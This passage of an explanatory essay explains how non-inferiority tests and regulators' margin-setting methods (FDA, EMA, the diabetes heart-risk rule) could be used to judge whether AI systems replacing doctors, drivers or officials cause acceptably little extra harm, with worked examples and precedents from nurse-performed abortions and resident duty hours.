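# Setting safety margins for AI that replaces human professionals

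## How non-inferiority tests work

When an AI system takes over work that a doctor, a driver or a benefits official used to do, somebody has to decide how much harm it may cause compared with the person it replaces. A regulator might require the system to be safer than the person, or might accept slightly more harm in exchange for shorter waits or service in places that have no professional. In either case, the regulator needs a number for the tolerable difference and a way to tell from a limited number of cases whether a system stays within it.

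Legislators have not always set the figure. The EU's AI Act requires accuracy, but according to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), it leaves organisations to choose the acceptance threshold, and therefore whether to measure a system against the average human or the best one. In Britain, the medicines regulator, the MHRA, published its *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* in September 2026. The report's foreword states that any technology, including AI, "has to prove its worth", though it is less clear what would count as proof.

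Medicines regulators have worked on a similar problem for decades. Many illnesses already have a drug that works, so it is natural to compare a new drug with the old one. The new drug may be worth having even if it is a little less effective. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, give the example of a treatment to prevent tuberculosis that gives up a small amount of benefit for a simpler dosing schedule or fewer side effects. Researchers usually evaluate such drugs with a non-inferiority test, a statistical test of whether a new option is worse than an existing one by more than an amount fixed in advance.

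### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

The more familiar kind of statistical test looks for a difference between two options. Researchers assume that the options are equally good (the null hypothesis) and reject this assumption only if their data would be very surprising if it were true. Otherwise, they report "no significant difference", which readers easily take to mean that the options are the same.

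A study that finds no significant difference between two groups has not shown that they are equivalent, because it may have been too small to detect a difference. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* notes that removing participants from a trial makes a non-significant result more likely, although the two groups are no more alike than before. A developer who wanted to report "no significant difference" between its AI and human doctors could therefore do so most reliably by testing on very few patients. A bigger study does not fully solve the problem, because a critic can always reply that a still bigger one would have found a difference, as Axelsson points out in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* (2025).

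The international guideline *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*, which the Japanese regulator PMDA publishes, calls it "inappropriate" to conclude non-inferiority because a test found no significant difference. Researchers have often done so anyway. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a survey by Greene and colleagues of 88 medical studies published between 1992 and 1996 that investigated or concluded equivalence. Of these, 59 based the claim on a non-significant difference test, and only 23% used a suitable test with a boundary set beforehand.

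The same doubt applies to some recent work on AI. A table in the review *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* lists an AI system that found 53 of 56 cases of disease, while a radiologist found all 56. The system correctly cleared 79% of the people without disease, compared with 87% for the radiologist. The entry reads "Noninferior (*P*=.10)" and gives no margin. If the p-value comes from an ordinary difference test, it does not show non-inferiority. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes an AI-assisted process for evaluating tenders as no worse than the all-human process because their rates of inconsistent decisions differed by 0.2% across 200 synthetic cases. On 200 cases, 0.2 percentage points is less than one decision. Whether "no worse" is justified depends on how uncertain that gap is and how large a gap would have mattered.

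### Reversing the burden of proof

A non-inferiority test swaps the starting assumption. The new option now counts as unacceptably worse until the data show otherwise, so a study that is too small works against whoever wants to introduce it. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the US drug regulator's guidance on the subject, states this in terms of benefit. For an AI system the outcome of interest is usually harm, where lower is better, and the two hypotheses become:

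- Null hypothesis: (AI harm rate) − (human harm rate) ≥ margin
- Alternative hypothesis: (AI harm rate) − (human harm rate) < margin

The margin is the largest increase in harm that the test treats as acceptable. Investigators have to fix it before they see the results. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) strongly discourages changing the margin later, because it is hard to convince anyone that the data did not prompt the change.

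An absolute margin is a difference in rates, such as 0.5 percentage points. A relative margin is a ratio, such as 20% more harm than the existing option causes. The choice matters most when harm is rare. An absolute margin of 0.5 percentage points allows 25% more harm if the existing rate is 2.0%, and 100% more if the existing rate is 0.5%.

The comparator is what the new option is measured against, which for AI is usually a human professional or the service people get now. Studies of AI already use quite different comparators. In *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*, the comparator was the clinicians' own reading of the same heart tracings. The margin was 5 percentage points, applied separately to the share of heart attacks correctly identified and the share of other patients correctly cleared. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) tested how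 well AI agents could work out what unfamiliar software does. It compared them with top human experts, using a margin of one point on a score of understanding.

Any trial covers only a sample of cases, so the difference it measures is an estimate. A 95% confidence interval is a range around that estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true difference in 95% of repeated trials. The AI passes if the upper end of the interval is below the margin. The interval leaves out 2.5% on each side, and only the harmful side counts here, so an AI that is truly worse by exactly the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing. The FDA and the European Medicines Agency both use this error rate.

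A non-inferiority trial also needs assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a difference between the options if one exists, which is not part of the arithmetic. If the test cases are so easy that anybody would get them right, the trial lacks assay sensitivity, and a poor system will look as good as a good professional. This would produce a disappointing result in a trial designed to find a difference, but it lets the poor system pass a non-inferiority trial.

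### A worked example

Suppose professionals harm 2.0% of the people they deal with, an AI system harms 2.2%, and the regulator has set an absolute margin of 0.5 percentage points. In a trial where professionals handle 5,000 cases and the AI handles another 5,000, the professionals harm 100 people and the AI harms 110. The estimated difference is 0.2 percentage points, well inside the margin.

The standard error measures how far such an estimate tends to stray by chance. For two rates it is:

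√(0.020 × 0.980 / 5,000 + 0.022 × 0.978 / 5,000) ≈ 0.0029, or 0.29 percentage points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from about −0.4 to +0.8 points. Its upper end is above 0.5, so the AI fails. The AI may be slightly safer than the professionals, but the trial has not ruled out that it is worse by more than the regulator will accept.

With 20,000 cases per arm, the standard error halves. The interval runs from about −0.1 to +0.48 and the AI passes, though the estimate is still 0.2 points. The table adds a much smaller trial and a much larger one with the same rates of harm.

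| Cases per arm | People harmed (professionals / AI) | 95% interval for the difference, in points | Ordinary difference test | Non-inferiority test, margin 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 / 11 | −1.6 to +2.0 | No significant difference | AI fails |
| 5,000 | 100 / 110 | −0.4 to +0.8 | No significant difference | AI fails |
| 20,000 | 400 / 440 | −0.1 to +0.48 | No significant difference | AI passes |
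| 100,000 | 2,000 / 2,200 | +0.07 to +0.33 | AI significantly worse | AI passes |

With 500 cases, a developer could truthfully report no significant difference even though the data are compatible with the AI causing twice as much harm as the professionals. In the 100,000-case trial, the whole interval lies above zero, so the AI is demonstrably more harmful, but it still passes because the whole interval also lies below the margin. Schumi and Wittes discuss this outcome, in which a treatment is both non-inferior and inferior. The two results are consistent because "non-inferior" means only "not worse by more than the margin". A regulator who finds this outcome unacceptable should have set a smaller margin. With a margin of zero, the test becomes an ordinary superiority test, in which the AI must be shown to be safer.

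The AI's pass at 20,000 cases is also fragile. If the true rates were exactly 2.0% and 2.2%, the AI would pass a trial of that size only about 55% of the time, because the upper end of the interval falls so close to the margin. With a relative margin of 20%, the AI would have failed, because the ratio of the two rates is 1.10, with an interval from about 0.96 to 1.26, and the upper end exceeds the permitted 1.20.

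The choice of margin therefore matters a good deal, and half a percentage point is just a round number that keeps the arithmetic simple. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends basing the margin on a substantive criterion. That is harder to do for harm to people than for the energy budgets and service agreements the guide discusses.

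### Where the comparison with drugs is loose

When a non-inferiority test is applied to AI, the AI system takes the place of the new drug, the professional that of the old drug, and having no professional that of the placebo. Investigators choose this design for drug trials mainly because giving seriously ill patients a placebo would be unethical when an effective drug exists. The usual aim is to show indirectly that the new drug beats a placebo. The FDA states that success shows the new drug is effective, which is a weaker claim than that it is as effective as the old one. The FDA's margins therefore start from the old drug's whole assured benefit over placebo (M1) and the part of that benefit that may acceptably be lost (M2).

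For professional work there is often no equivalent of M1, since few researchers would withhold doctors from emergency patients to measure what doctors add. Axelsson describes a milder version of this problem in psychotherapy and surgery, where a convincing placebo is hard to devise, and suggests using waiting lists or minimal interventions as a rough baseline. The FDA's guidance also doesn't quite fit the AI question, because it deals with effectiveness and makes no recommendations on using non-inferiority trials to evaluate safety. The European draft comes closer, because it recognises "non-inferior safety" as an aim in its own right, with the margin set as an acceptable increase in risk.

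Drugs also stay the same after approval, whereas software changes. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) calls this the update problem: medical regulation was developed for products that do not change, and a regulator who approves a system that keeps learning may expose patients to risks that arise only afterwards. Systems that do not learn after release can change too. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, lists updates to the underlying model, prompts, data sources and connected tools as changes that may alter an agent's behaviour. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can set out planned changes to a medical device in advance. It can then make the covered changes without a new application for each, as the lawyers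 Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). The original trial may therefore never have tested the version in use, and the evidence for that version must come from elsewhere. Participants in a workshop that Bürger, Besouw and colleagues describe in *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) liked the drug analogy partly because it includes surveillance after release as well as trials before it.

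Copies of an AI system share its flaws. In a large trial, five thousand cases in the human arm might involve hundreds of doctors, whose mistakes are partly independent, while the same number in the AI arm involve one model. If that model mishandles an unusual kind of case that the trial didn't include, every copy will mishandle it (engineers call this common-cause failure). A second opinion may also be of little use to the person affected, because it may come from the same model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) argues that when banks or employers rely on a common model, applying elsewhere protects an applicant much less than it would if errors were independent.

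Buying models from different suppliers may reduce shared errors less than one would hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind across 568 questions. These correlations probably overstate how similar the models are, because all three forecast the same events, and a surprising outcome pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction, including human forecasters'.

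Finally, unlike drugs, many AI systems give their output to a person who can overrule it, so a trial measures the system and the person together. The tender study compared an AI working alongside a human with two humans, so its result provides little evidence of how the AI would perform alone. This is presumably why *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* recommends that investigators describe the skills that users need, the setting, and how people handle the system's inputs and outputs. If a hospital approves a system because of a supervised trial and later removes the supervisor, it is using the system in a way that the trial did not test.

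People hold three main views on the standard AI should meet. Some think it need only match what people get now, others that it must match a careful and competent professional, and others that harm must stay below a fixed limit regardless of how well humans perform. They disagree about which human performance to measure against, how much extra harm to allow, whether a given comparison could have detected a difference, and how to handle rare but catastrophic failures.

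## How medicines regulators choose a margin

The half-point margin in the worked example was chosen only for convenience. Medicines regulators expect a reason for the number. The FDA's 2016 guidance and a draft guideline from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) set out what counts as an acceptable reason. EMA's draft of October 2025, *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials*, is due to replace European guidelines from 2000 and 2005. Consultation closed on 31 May 2026, and EMA's web page still listed the document as a draft in August 2026.

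Regulators justify a margin according to what the trial has to show, and the European Medicines Agency distinguishes three aims. The usual aim is to show absolute efficacy, which means that the new drug beats a placebo. The agency commonly expects relative efficacy, which means that the new drug is nearly as good as the old one, when losing part of the old drug's effect could cause serious, long-term or irreversible harm. A trial may also aim to show non-inferior safety, where the outcome is the risk of an adverse reaction. Data from earlier trials can largely determine the margin for absolute efficacy, but the margins for relative efficacy and safety depend on what people are prepared to accept.

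### Estimating M1 from old trials

To show that a new drug works without giving anyone a placebo, investigators need to know how much better the old drug is than a placebo. They pool the results of the randomised trials that compared the two and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the average effect. M1 is usually the end of that interval nearest to zero, because the old drug's true effect might be that small. If the new drug is worse than the old one by less than M1, it must still be better than a placebo.

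The FDA illustrates this with streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. In the pooled trials it lowered mortality by 2.6 percentage points, and the lower end of the confidence interval was 2.1 points, which became M1. The agency then judged that a new clot-dissolving drug should lose no more than half of this benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. A trial of a newer drug, reteplase, ruled out an increase in mortality of that size, and the FDA approved reteplase.

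The same steps work for ratios, except that half of an effect is its square root. Between 1989 and 1993, researchers published six placebo trials of warfarin, which prevents strokes in people with a type of irregular heartbeat. In the pooled results, the risk on warfarin was 0.361 times the risk on placebo, with an interval from 0.248 to 0.527. At the cautious end, 0.527, going without warfarin multiplies the risk by 1/0.527, or about 1.90, which is M1. An M2 that preserves half of warfarin's effect is the square root of M1, or about 1.38. When investigators compared a newer drug, ximelagatran, with warfarin, they estimated a risk ratio of 1.39, with an interval from 0.91 to 2.12. The upper end exceeds even M1, so the trial did not show that ximelagatran was better than a placebo.

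Sometimes the old trials yield no M1. Six large trials tested whether aspirin prevents death after a heart attack. In the largest, 10.9% of patients on aspirin died, compared with 9.7% on placebo. The pooled interval for the risk ratio across all six ran from 0.69 to 1.08, which includes 1, the value for no effect. The FDA concludes that investigators cannot use aspirin as the comparator in a non-inferiority trial on mortality. They also can't leave out the largest trial to obtain a margin unless they have a good clinical or scientific reason.

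### The constancy assumption

M1 is based on how the old drug performed in earlier trials. The new trial has no placebo group, so investigators have to assume that the old drug still works as well as it did then, which is called the constancy assumption. If the old drug's effect has shrunk, M1 is too large, and a new drug that does nothing might pass.

A drug's effect might shrink because the treatments given alongside it have changed. In older trials, a class of heart drugs called ACE inhibitors reduced deaths from heart failure when doctors added them to the treatments of the time. Doctors now also prescribe beta blockers and spironolactone, and according to the FDA nobody knows whether ACE inhibitors add as much benefit on top of those. Statisticians can calculate a confidence interval for the results of the old trials, but the agency describes the uncertainty about whether the effect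 has stayed constant as "largely unquantifiable".

A drug's effect can also be constant in relative terms but not in absolute terms. In one of the FDA's illustrations, a drug always cuts treatment failures by a quarter. Among very sick patients it cuts them from 80% to 60%, which suggests an M1 of 20 percentage points. Among healthier patients it cuts them from 20% to 15%, a benefit of only 5 points. A new drug tested in those patients could be much worse than a placebo and still stay within a 20-point margin. Similarly, mortality in the placebo groups for the clot-dissolving drugs was falling as general care improved, so the FDA switched to a relative margin for later products.

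Regulators allow for such changes by requiring the new drug to preserve part of M1. The European Medicines Agency usually expects this part to be "clearly larger than 0%". It also wants investigators to check afterwards whether the old drug performed as expected in the new trial, because if it didn't, the margin may no longer be appropriate. The FDA warns against cutting M1 by an automatic fraction and prefers adjustments that address a specific concern, such as a different mix of men and women.

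### Fixed margins and the synthesis method

The European Medicines Agency works through an example in which higher scores are better. The old drug beats placebo by 13 points, with an interval from 10 to 16, so M1 is 10. If the new drug must preserve 60% of this benefit, the margin is 40% of 10, or 4 points. A new drug that stays within this margin preserves at least 60%, because 10 is a cautious estimate of the old drug's effect. If the true effect is 13, a loss of 4 leaves 9, or 69% of the benefit.

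Suppose the new drug scores 5 points higher than the old one in the new trial, with a 95% interval from −1 to 11. The lower end is above −4, so the new drug passes. This is the fixed-margin method, also called the 95%-95% method because it uses one 95% interval for the old trials and another for the new trial.

The synthesis method combines both sets of data in a single calculation. The new drug is 5 points better than the old drug, which is 13 points better than placebo, so the new drug should be about 18 points better than placebo. Both methods give this estimate, but they differ in how they combine the standard errors, which are 3.06 for the new trial and 1.53 for the old ones:

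- Fixed margin: 3.06 + 1.53 = 4.59, which gives an interval from 9.0 to 27.0
- Synthesis: √(3.06² + 1.53²) = 3.42, which gives an interval from 11.3 to 24.7

The fixed-margin method in effect assumes that the old trials and the new trial both erred in the unlucky direction. The synthesis method takes into account that independent errors partly cancel, so it is easier to pass. If the new drug had scored only 1.5 points higher than the old one, with the same standard errors, it would have failed the fixed-margin test (the lower end of its interval would be −4.5) but passed a synthesis test for preserving 60%.

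Drug companies' statisticians like the synthesis method because it is easier to pass, so trials can be smaller. But investigators who use it fix in advance only the percentage of the old drug's effect that the new drug must preserve. They can't say beforehand how many points worse the new drug may be, or how many more deaths it may allow, so doctors can't judge whether the loss is tolerable. Both methods also depend on constancy, but the fixed-margin method's wider interval leaves some room for small departures from it. The FDA therefore prefers a fixed margin for showing that a drug works at all, and accepts synthesis for showing how much of the old drug's effect it preserves. The European Medicines Agency might accept synthesis for showing that a drug works at all, if the company justifies it sufficiently. The agency adds that even the fixed-margin method's extra caution may be too little,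 since nobody knows how large it is until the new trial is complete.

### Choosing M2

A new drug that stays within M1 may still have lost nearly all of the old drug's benefit. If the disease is serious enough to make a placebo unethical, it would be odd to approve a drug that is barely better than a placebo. M2 is the largest loss that doctors would accept, and it can never exceed M1. The FDA describes it as a matter of clinical judgement.

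In trials of heart drugs, M2 is usually half of M1. The FDA acknowledges that half is typical at least partly because showing that more of the effect was preserved would require impractically large trials. In antibiotic trials, M2 is commonly 10 to 15 percentage points, because antibiotics have large effects. The FDA is more flexible about M2 than about M1, and might accept a trial that showed 48% of the effect preserved where the plan said 50%. It accepted weaker evidence for the cancer drug Xeloda. One trial ruled out a loss of more than 39% of the comparator's effect on survival, but the other ruled out only a loss of more than 90%. The agency also took into account that more tumours responded to Xeloda, and that the drug closely resembled the one it was meant to replace.

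The European Medicines Agency is stricter about the reasons a company may give, and rules out three of them:

- **The margin is achievable.** If no trial of feasible size could exclude a relevant loss, the company should acknowledge that it cannot show non-inferiority to the expected standard. It should not pick a margin that its trial can meet.
- **The new drug will have other advantages.** A company may not widen the margin because it assumes that its drug will be safer or easier to take. It should test such advantages separately, and the regulator can weigh them once the results are in.
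- **The new drug preserves a set fraction of the effect.** This can support a claim that the drug is better than nothing, but it doesn't show that the loss is acceptable to patients.

The ban on relying on a fraction of the old drug's benefit matters most when that drug is very effective. Suppose it cuts deaths from 40 in 100 patients to 10. With a new drug that preserved half of this benefit, there would be 15 more deaths per 100 patients than with the old one, and few doctors would call that nearly as good. The agency instead wants companies to look at which differences earlier trials in the field treated as relevant or irrelevant, and to consult experts or patients' representatives, especially where evidence is sparse.

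The agencies seem to differ on the other two points. The FDA lets the practicality of sample sizes influence M2, and it lists fewer serious side effects among the reasons for a wider margin. The difference on side effects may be smaller than it looks, because in one passage the FDA refers to advantages that the drug has been shown to have, which is close to the European position. On feasibility, the European rule seems more defensible, because the size of trial a company can afford has no bearing on how much harm patients should accept.

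Industry objected to M2 from the start. EFSPI, a federation of European drug-industry statisticians, responded to the FDA's 2010 draft in *Comments on Draft FDA "Guidance for Industry"*. It argued that M2 is subjective and that companies with different advisers would arrive at different figures. It wanted M1 to suffice. A company that can run a placebo trial has to show only that its drug beats the placebo, and EFSPI thought it unfair to ask for more when ethics forces a company to use an active comparator. It also asked what M2 should be when the outcome is death, and whether it should be zero. The FDA kept M2 in the final version and did not supply a new definition, according to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*.

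M2 is subjective, as the statisticians said, but that is no reason to drop it, since M1 alone would let through a drug that had lost most of the benefit of a life-saving treatment. The FDA's defence cites a 1995 US government statement that a new therapy must be as effective as approved alternatives if the disease is life-threatening, can cause irreversible harm, or is a serious contagious illness. That explains why regulators need some limit on the loss of benefit, but not where they should set it.

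### When the outcome is harm

For efficacy, the old trials set an upper limit on the margin, because a drug that loses more than M1 may be no better than no treatment. There is no such limit for added risk. If 20 in every 1,000 patients have a heart attack on existing treatment, a regulator can't use statistics to decide whether 22 or 26 would be too many. That depends on how bad a heart attack is, the new drug's benefits and what else the patients could take. Regulators can't avoid this judgment by setting the margin at zero, because a drug exactly as safe as the old one would then pass only 2.5% of the time, however large the trial. The European Medicines Agency therefore asks for a clinical justification of a safety margin. Statisticians can then use the margin to calculate how many patients the trial needs.

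The FDA set a figure of this kind in 2008, for drugs against type 2 diabetes. Companies had been winning approval by showing that their drugs lowered blood sugar, but there were signs that some of these drugs damaged the heart. In a briefing paper, the FDA (2018) listed the findings that had raised concern. One analysis of 42 trials suggested that rosiglitazone increased the risk of a heart attack by 43%. In trials, 1.47% of patients taking another drug, muraglitazar, died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 0.67% in the control groups.

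Under FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), a company had to compare heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular disease in patients who took its drug with those in a control group, and calculate a 95% interval for the risk ratio. What happened next depended on the upper end of the interval:

| Upper end of the interval | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or above | The company should run a large safety trial before applying for approval |
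| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | The FDA could approve the drug, but would generally require a further trial to bring the upper end below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | The company would generally not need a further trial |

The FDA considered the estimated ratio as well as the limits. It said that an estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end of the confidence interval were below 1.8. The lower end would then be above 1.25, so the drug would almost certainly be harmful.

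The figure of 1.3 appears to come from an expert panel that the FDA convened in July 2008. According to the FDA's briefing paper, most of its members thought that an upper limit between 1.2 and 1.4 was reasonable, and 1.3 is the middle of that range. Neither the rule nor the briefing paper explains 1.8. Its practical effect is easy to calculate, though. For a drug that adds no risk, a trial with two equal groups has a 90% chance of meeting a limit if it records about this many events:

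4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln limit)²

This comes to about 122 events for a limit of 1.8 and about 610 for a limit of 1.3. SUSTAIN-6, a trial of the drug semaglutide that aimed at the 1.8 limit, was designed for at least 122 events. The looser limit let a company apply for approval with a fifth as many events, which may be why the FDA chose it.

The rule produced far more data. Before it, the FDA had assessed saxagliptin's heart risk from 40 events, whereas the trial that followed recorded 1,222. By 2018 companies had completed such trials for eight drugs, and none had found an increase in the events the rule covered. Some found fewer, and RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA later approved two of the drugs for reducing deaths from cardiovascular disease. The saxagliptin trial also found more hospital admissions for heart failure, but its main measure did not include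 them, so the safety margin did not limit that harm.

A decade of trials did not settle where to set the limits. FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019) record that a second panel, in October 2018, reached no consensus on 1.8 and 1.3. Most members wanted to replace the two-step approach, and many favoured a single limit before approval, such as 1.5. The panel voted only 10 to 9 that every new diabetes drug should have to exclude an unacceptable increase in heart risk, even if earlier studies had raised no concern.

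In March 2020 the FDA withdrew the rule. Its draft replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), sets no general limit on the risk ratio. It calls for at least 4,000 patient-years of experience with the drug in late-stage trials, with at least 1,500 patients taking it for a year or more and at least 500 for two years or more. Set numbers of the patients must be over 65 or have heart or kidney disease. A company may still have to exclude a particular degree of risk if a specific concern arises. Otherwise the draft leaves the acceptable level of harm to the FDA's judgement of each drug.

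### What carries over to AI

To follow the same procedure for an AI system that replaces triage nurses, who decide which patients a doctor should see first, a regulator would begin by pooling trials that compared triage by nurses with no triage. As with emergency doctors, few such trials are likely to exist, since there was little reason to run one where nobody doubted that a profession was useful. Regulators therefore usually lack the data to estimate M1.

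The FDA describes substitutes for missing placebo trials. If the comparator has beaten another active treatment, investigators can use that difference as a conservative M1. For an AI system that replaces specialists, a trial in which specialists outperformed generalists might serve this purpose. Investigators can also use historical records if the comparator's effect is very large. For bacterial pneumonia, the FDA relied on studies from the 1920s to the 1960s, in which between 31% and 82% of untreated patients died, compared with 5% to 17% of those who received antibacterial drugs, so it accepted a margin of about 10 percentage points. It would not accept a margin based on historical cure rates of 40% without treatment and 55% with it, because a different definition of the disease or better general care could explain the gap. Some surgery might have a large enough effect to meet this standard,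 but the historical evidence is unlikely to be so clear for a benefits official or a family doctor dealing with minor complaints.

Drivers pose a different difficulty. A driver doesn't reduce harm compared with having no driver, because without one there is no journey and no crash. The question about a self-driving car is closer to the European aim of non-inferior safety, which has no M1.

Without M1, the regulator also cannot apply the rule that M2 may not exceed M1. Suppose the margin is again half a percentage point, and patients come to harm in 2.0% of the cases that nurses handle. If the harm rate without triage is 6.0%, an AI system within the margin still prevents most of the harm that the nurses prevent. But if the rate without triage is only 2.3%, a system with a harm rate of 2.4% is within the margin and worse than no triage. A regulator that has never measured the rate without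 triage cannot tell which situation it is in.

A regulator also relies on the constancy assumption if it compares an AI system with professionals' error rates from years ago. Staffing, equipment and the mix of cases may have changed since then. Testing the system and current professionals on the same cases reduces this problem.

Industry's proposal to rely on M1 alone does not help here, so the margin depends entirely on M2. The European restrictions on how to justify M2 still make sense for AI. A developer who expects its system to shorten waiting times should measure waiting times rather than ask for a wider margin on harm. If the harm is so rare that no feasible trial could exclude a serious increase, the developer should say so. The European Medicines Agency's advice to consult patients' representatives would extend to passengers and benefit claimants. They would have to consider directly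 how much added risk they would accept, much as the 2008 panel did for heart attacks and strokes.

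## The view that AI need only match what people get now

Nearly half of American adults have high blood pressure, and only one in four patients has it under control, although effective treatment is usually cheap. PHTI, a US institute that evaluates health technology, reported these figures in a February 2026 report on AI that treats patients with little or no supervision. Some people argue from figures like these that regulators should allow an AI system once it does no worse than the present service, even if it falls short of good care, because patients already come to harm through mistakes, delays and lack of care. Axios' *Future of Health Care* quotes supporters who see the greatest risk in "continuing to rely on a system that cannot meet current or future demand".

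Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, argues on similar grounds that Utah's pilot deserves serious analysis. Many patients can't easily reach or afford a doctor to renew a prescription, and doctors who answer such requests by email aren't paid for it.

### Two versions of the view

The like-for-like version compares the AI with the professional it replaces, and the AI must not be worse by more than a margin. The net-benefit version compares the AI with what would otherwise happen to everyone who needs the service, including people who would get no care at all. The AI is acceptable if total harm falls.

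Suppose 1,000 people in a district need care. Professionals see 600 of them and harm 2.0%, or 12 people. The other 400 see nobody, and 6.0% of them, or 24 people, come to harm. The total is 36 people, or 3.6%. An AI system that could see all 1,000 would reduce total harm if its harm rate were below 3.6%. The like-for-like version, with a margin of half a percentage point, would require a rate below 2.5%.

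The net-benefit limit is the average rate of harm across everyone who needs care, so it rises as more people go without. If professionals saw only 400 of the 1,000 people, it would be 4.4%. The limit can also be stricter than the like-for-like margin. Where everybody already sees a professional, it is 2.0%, so an AI system with a rate of 2.4% would fail despite being within the like-for-like margin.

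To apply the net-benefit version, a regulator also needs to know how often people who get no care come to harm. This data is often missing, as in the triage example.

### When nurses and midwives replaced doctors

Health regulators have already used non-inferiority studies to decide whether one group of workers may take over work from another. Until 2014, California allowed only doctors to perform aspiration abortions, in which a clinician empties the uterus by suction. A state pilot programme can waive such rules so that researchers can test new roles for health workers.

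Under one of these waivers, Weitz, Taylor and colleagues compared 5,812 early abortions by doctors with 5,675 by newly trained nurse practitioners, midwives and physician assistants (*Safety of aspiration abortion performed by nurse practitioners, certified nurse midwives*, 2013). They had decided in advance to accept a complication rate up to 2 percentage points higher in the new group. The rate was 0.9% for the doctors and 1.8% for the new group, a difference of 0.87 points (95% interval 0.45 to 1.29). The whole interval was below 2 points, so the new group passed, and the researchers called the results "clinically equivalent".

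However, the whole interval is above zero, so the new group did have more complications, as in the largest trial in the earlier worked example. UCSF's announcement, *Study: Abortions Are Safe When Performed By Nurse Practitioners* (2013), reported that the rates were statistically no different, which the interval contradicts. The margin was also generous. Doctors had a complication rate of 0.9%, and the margin would have allowed the new group a rate of 2.9%, more than three times as high.

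There were good reasons not to be alarmed by the doubled rate. Most of the complications were minor, such as incomplete abortions and mild infections. The 40 new clinicians had only just trained, while the nearly 100 doctors had an average of 14 years' experience. The researchers did not assign patients at random, but when they matched similar patients in the two groups, the difference was almost the same (0.83 points). Random assignment is possible in this field. Diaz Olavarrieta, Ganatra and colleagues randomised women between nurses and doctors for medication abortions in *Nurse versus physician-provision of early medical abortion in Mexico* (2015).

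California's legislators knew about the higher rate. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2013), a staff analysis for members, gave both figures and added that complications would probably become rarer as the new clinicians gained experience. It also repeated the researchers' argument that the change would bring a net benefit, because if more clinicians could perform early abortions, fewer women would need later ones, which are riskier and cost more. Nationally, 92% of abortions take place in the first trimester, compared with 87% among Californian women on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes.

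Nobody had measured the size of this benefit. The same analysis acknowledged that women facing a shortage of providers might travel or wait, and that nobody knew whether the shortage reduced the number of abortions. Because all the patients in the study had already reached a clinic, the researchers could measure the extra complications (about nine per 1,000 abortions) but not how many women would get care earlier.

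The governor signed the bill in October 2013. The California Legislature's *AB 154* (2013) requires the new clinicians to complete approved training and follow written procedures for supervision by a doctor, emergency care and the transfer of patients to a doctor or hospital. The legislators thus kept much of the support the new clinicians had during the pilot, rather than relying on the study alone.

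### Longer shifts for trainee doctors

*Patient Safety Outcomes Under Flexible and Standard Resident Duty-Hour Rules* (Silber, Bellini and colleagues, 2019) reports on the iCOMPARE trial, which changed doctors' hours rather than replacing the doctors. The researchers randomised 63 American training programmes in internal medicine. Some kept the existing shift limits, which were 16 hours for the most junior doctors, while the others could set shifts of any length within an 80-hour week. The researchers compared the change in 30-day patient mortality between the two groups, from the year before the trial to the trial year, and set a margin of 1 percentage point.

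Mortality fell from 12.6% to 12.5% in the flexible programmes and from 12.7% to 12.2% in the standard ones, so the flexible programmes did worse by about 0.4 points. The upper end of the interval was 0.93 points, just inside the margin, and the researchers concluded that flexible hours had not adversely affected mortality. But they used a one-sided 95% interval, so a programme that was truly worse by the full margin would have a 5% chance of passing. Drug regulators usually allow only a 2.5% chance, and the trial would have narrowly failed that test because its p-value was 0.03.

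The flexible programmes also failed the non-inferiority test for 30-day readmissions and long hospital stays. In a companion study of 398 trainees, Basner and colleagues found that those on flexible hours slept about ten minutes less a day, within the half-hour margin. Flexible hours failed the non-inferiority test for alertness, because the data were compatible with 1.6 extra lapses on a short attention test and the margin was one lapse.

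Hopkins (2019), in *iCOMPARE, what value does it add to resident duty-hour discussions?*, calculated that the mortality margin would have allowed 2,646 extra deaths in the trial, or nearly 80,000 a year if applied across the United States. Neither the patients nor the trainees had given consent. According to Hopkins, the council that accredits the training programmes nevertheless cited iCOMPARE as a major justification for permitting 28-hour shifts. The council had also paid for part of the trial, according to the trial protocol, *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety*.

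Later evidence does not show that the council was wrong. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency* (2025), a systematic review, found no significant effect of shorter shifts on mortality in the two randomised trials. The observational studies mostly favoured shorter shifts, but their results varied widely. Still, a margin of one death per 100 patients is hard to defend as a small loss, and anyone who cites iCOMPARE as a precedent for AI should be prepared to defend it.

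### The cost of waiting

The net-benefit argument is best known from self-driving cars. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, compared a policy of allowing automated cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with one of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

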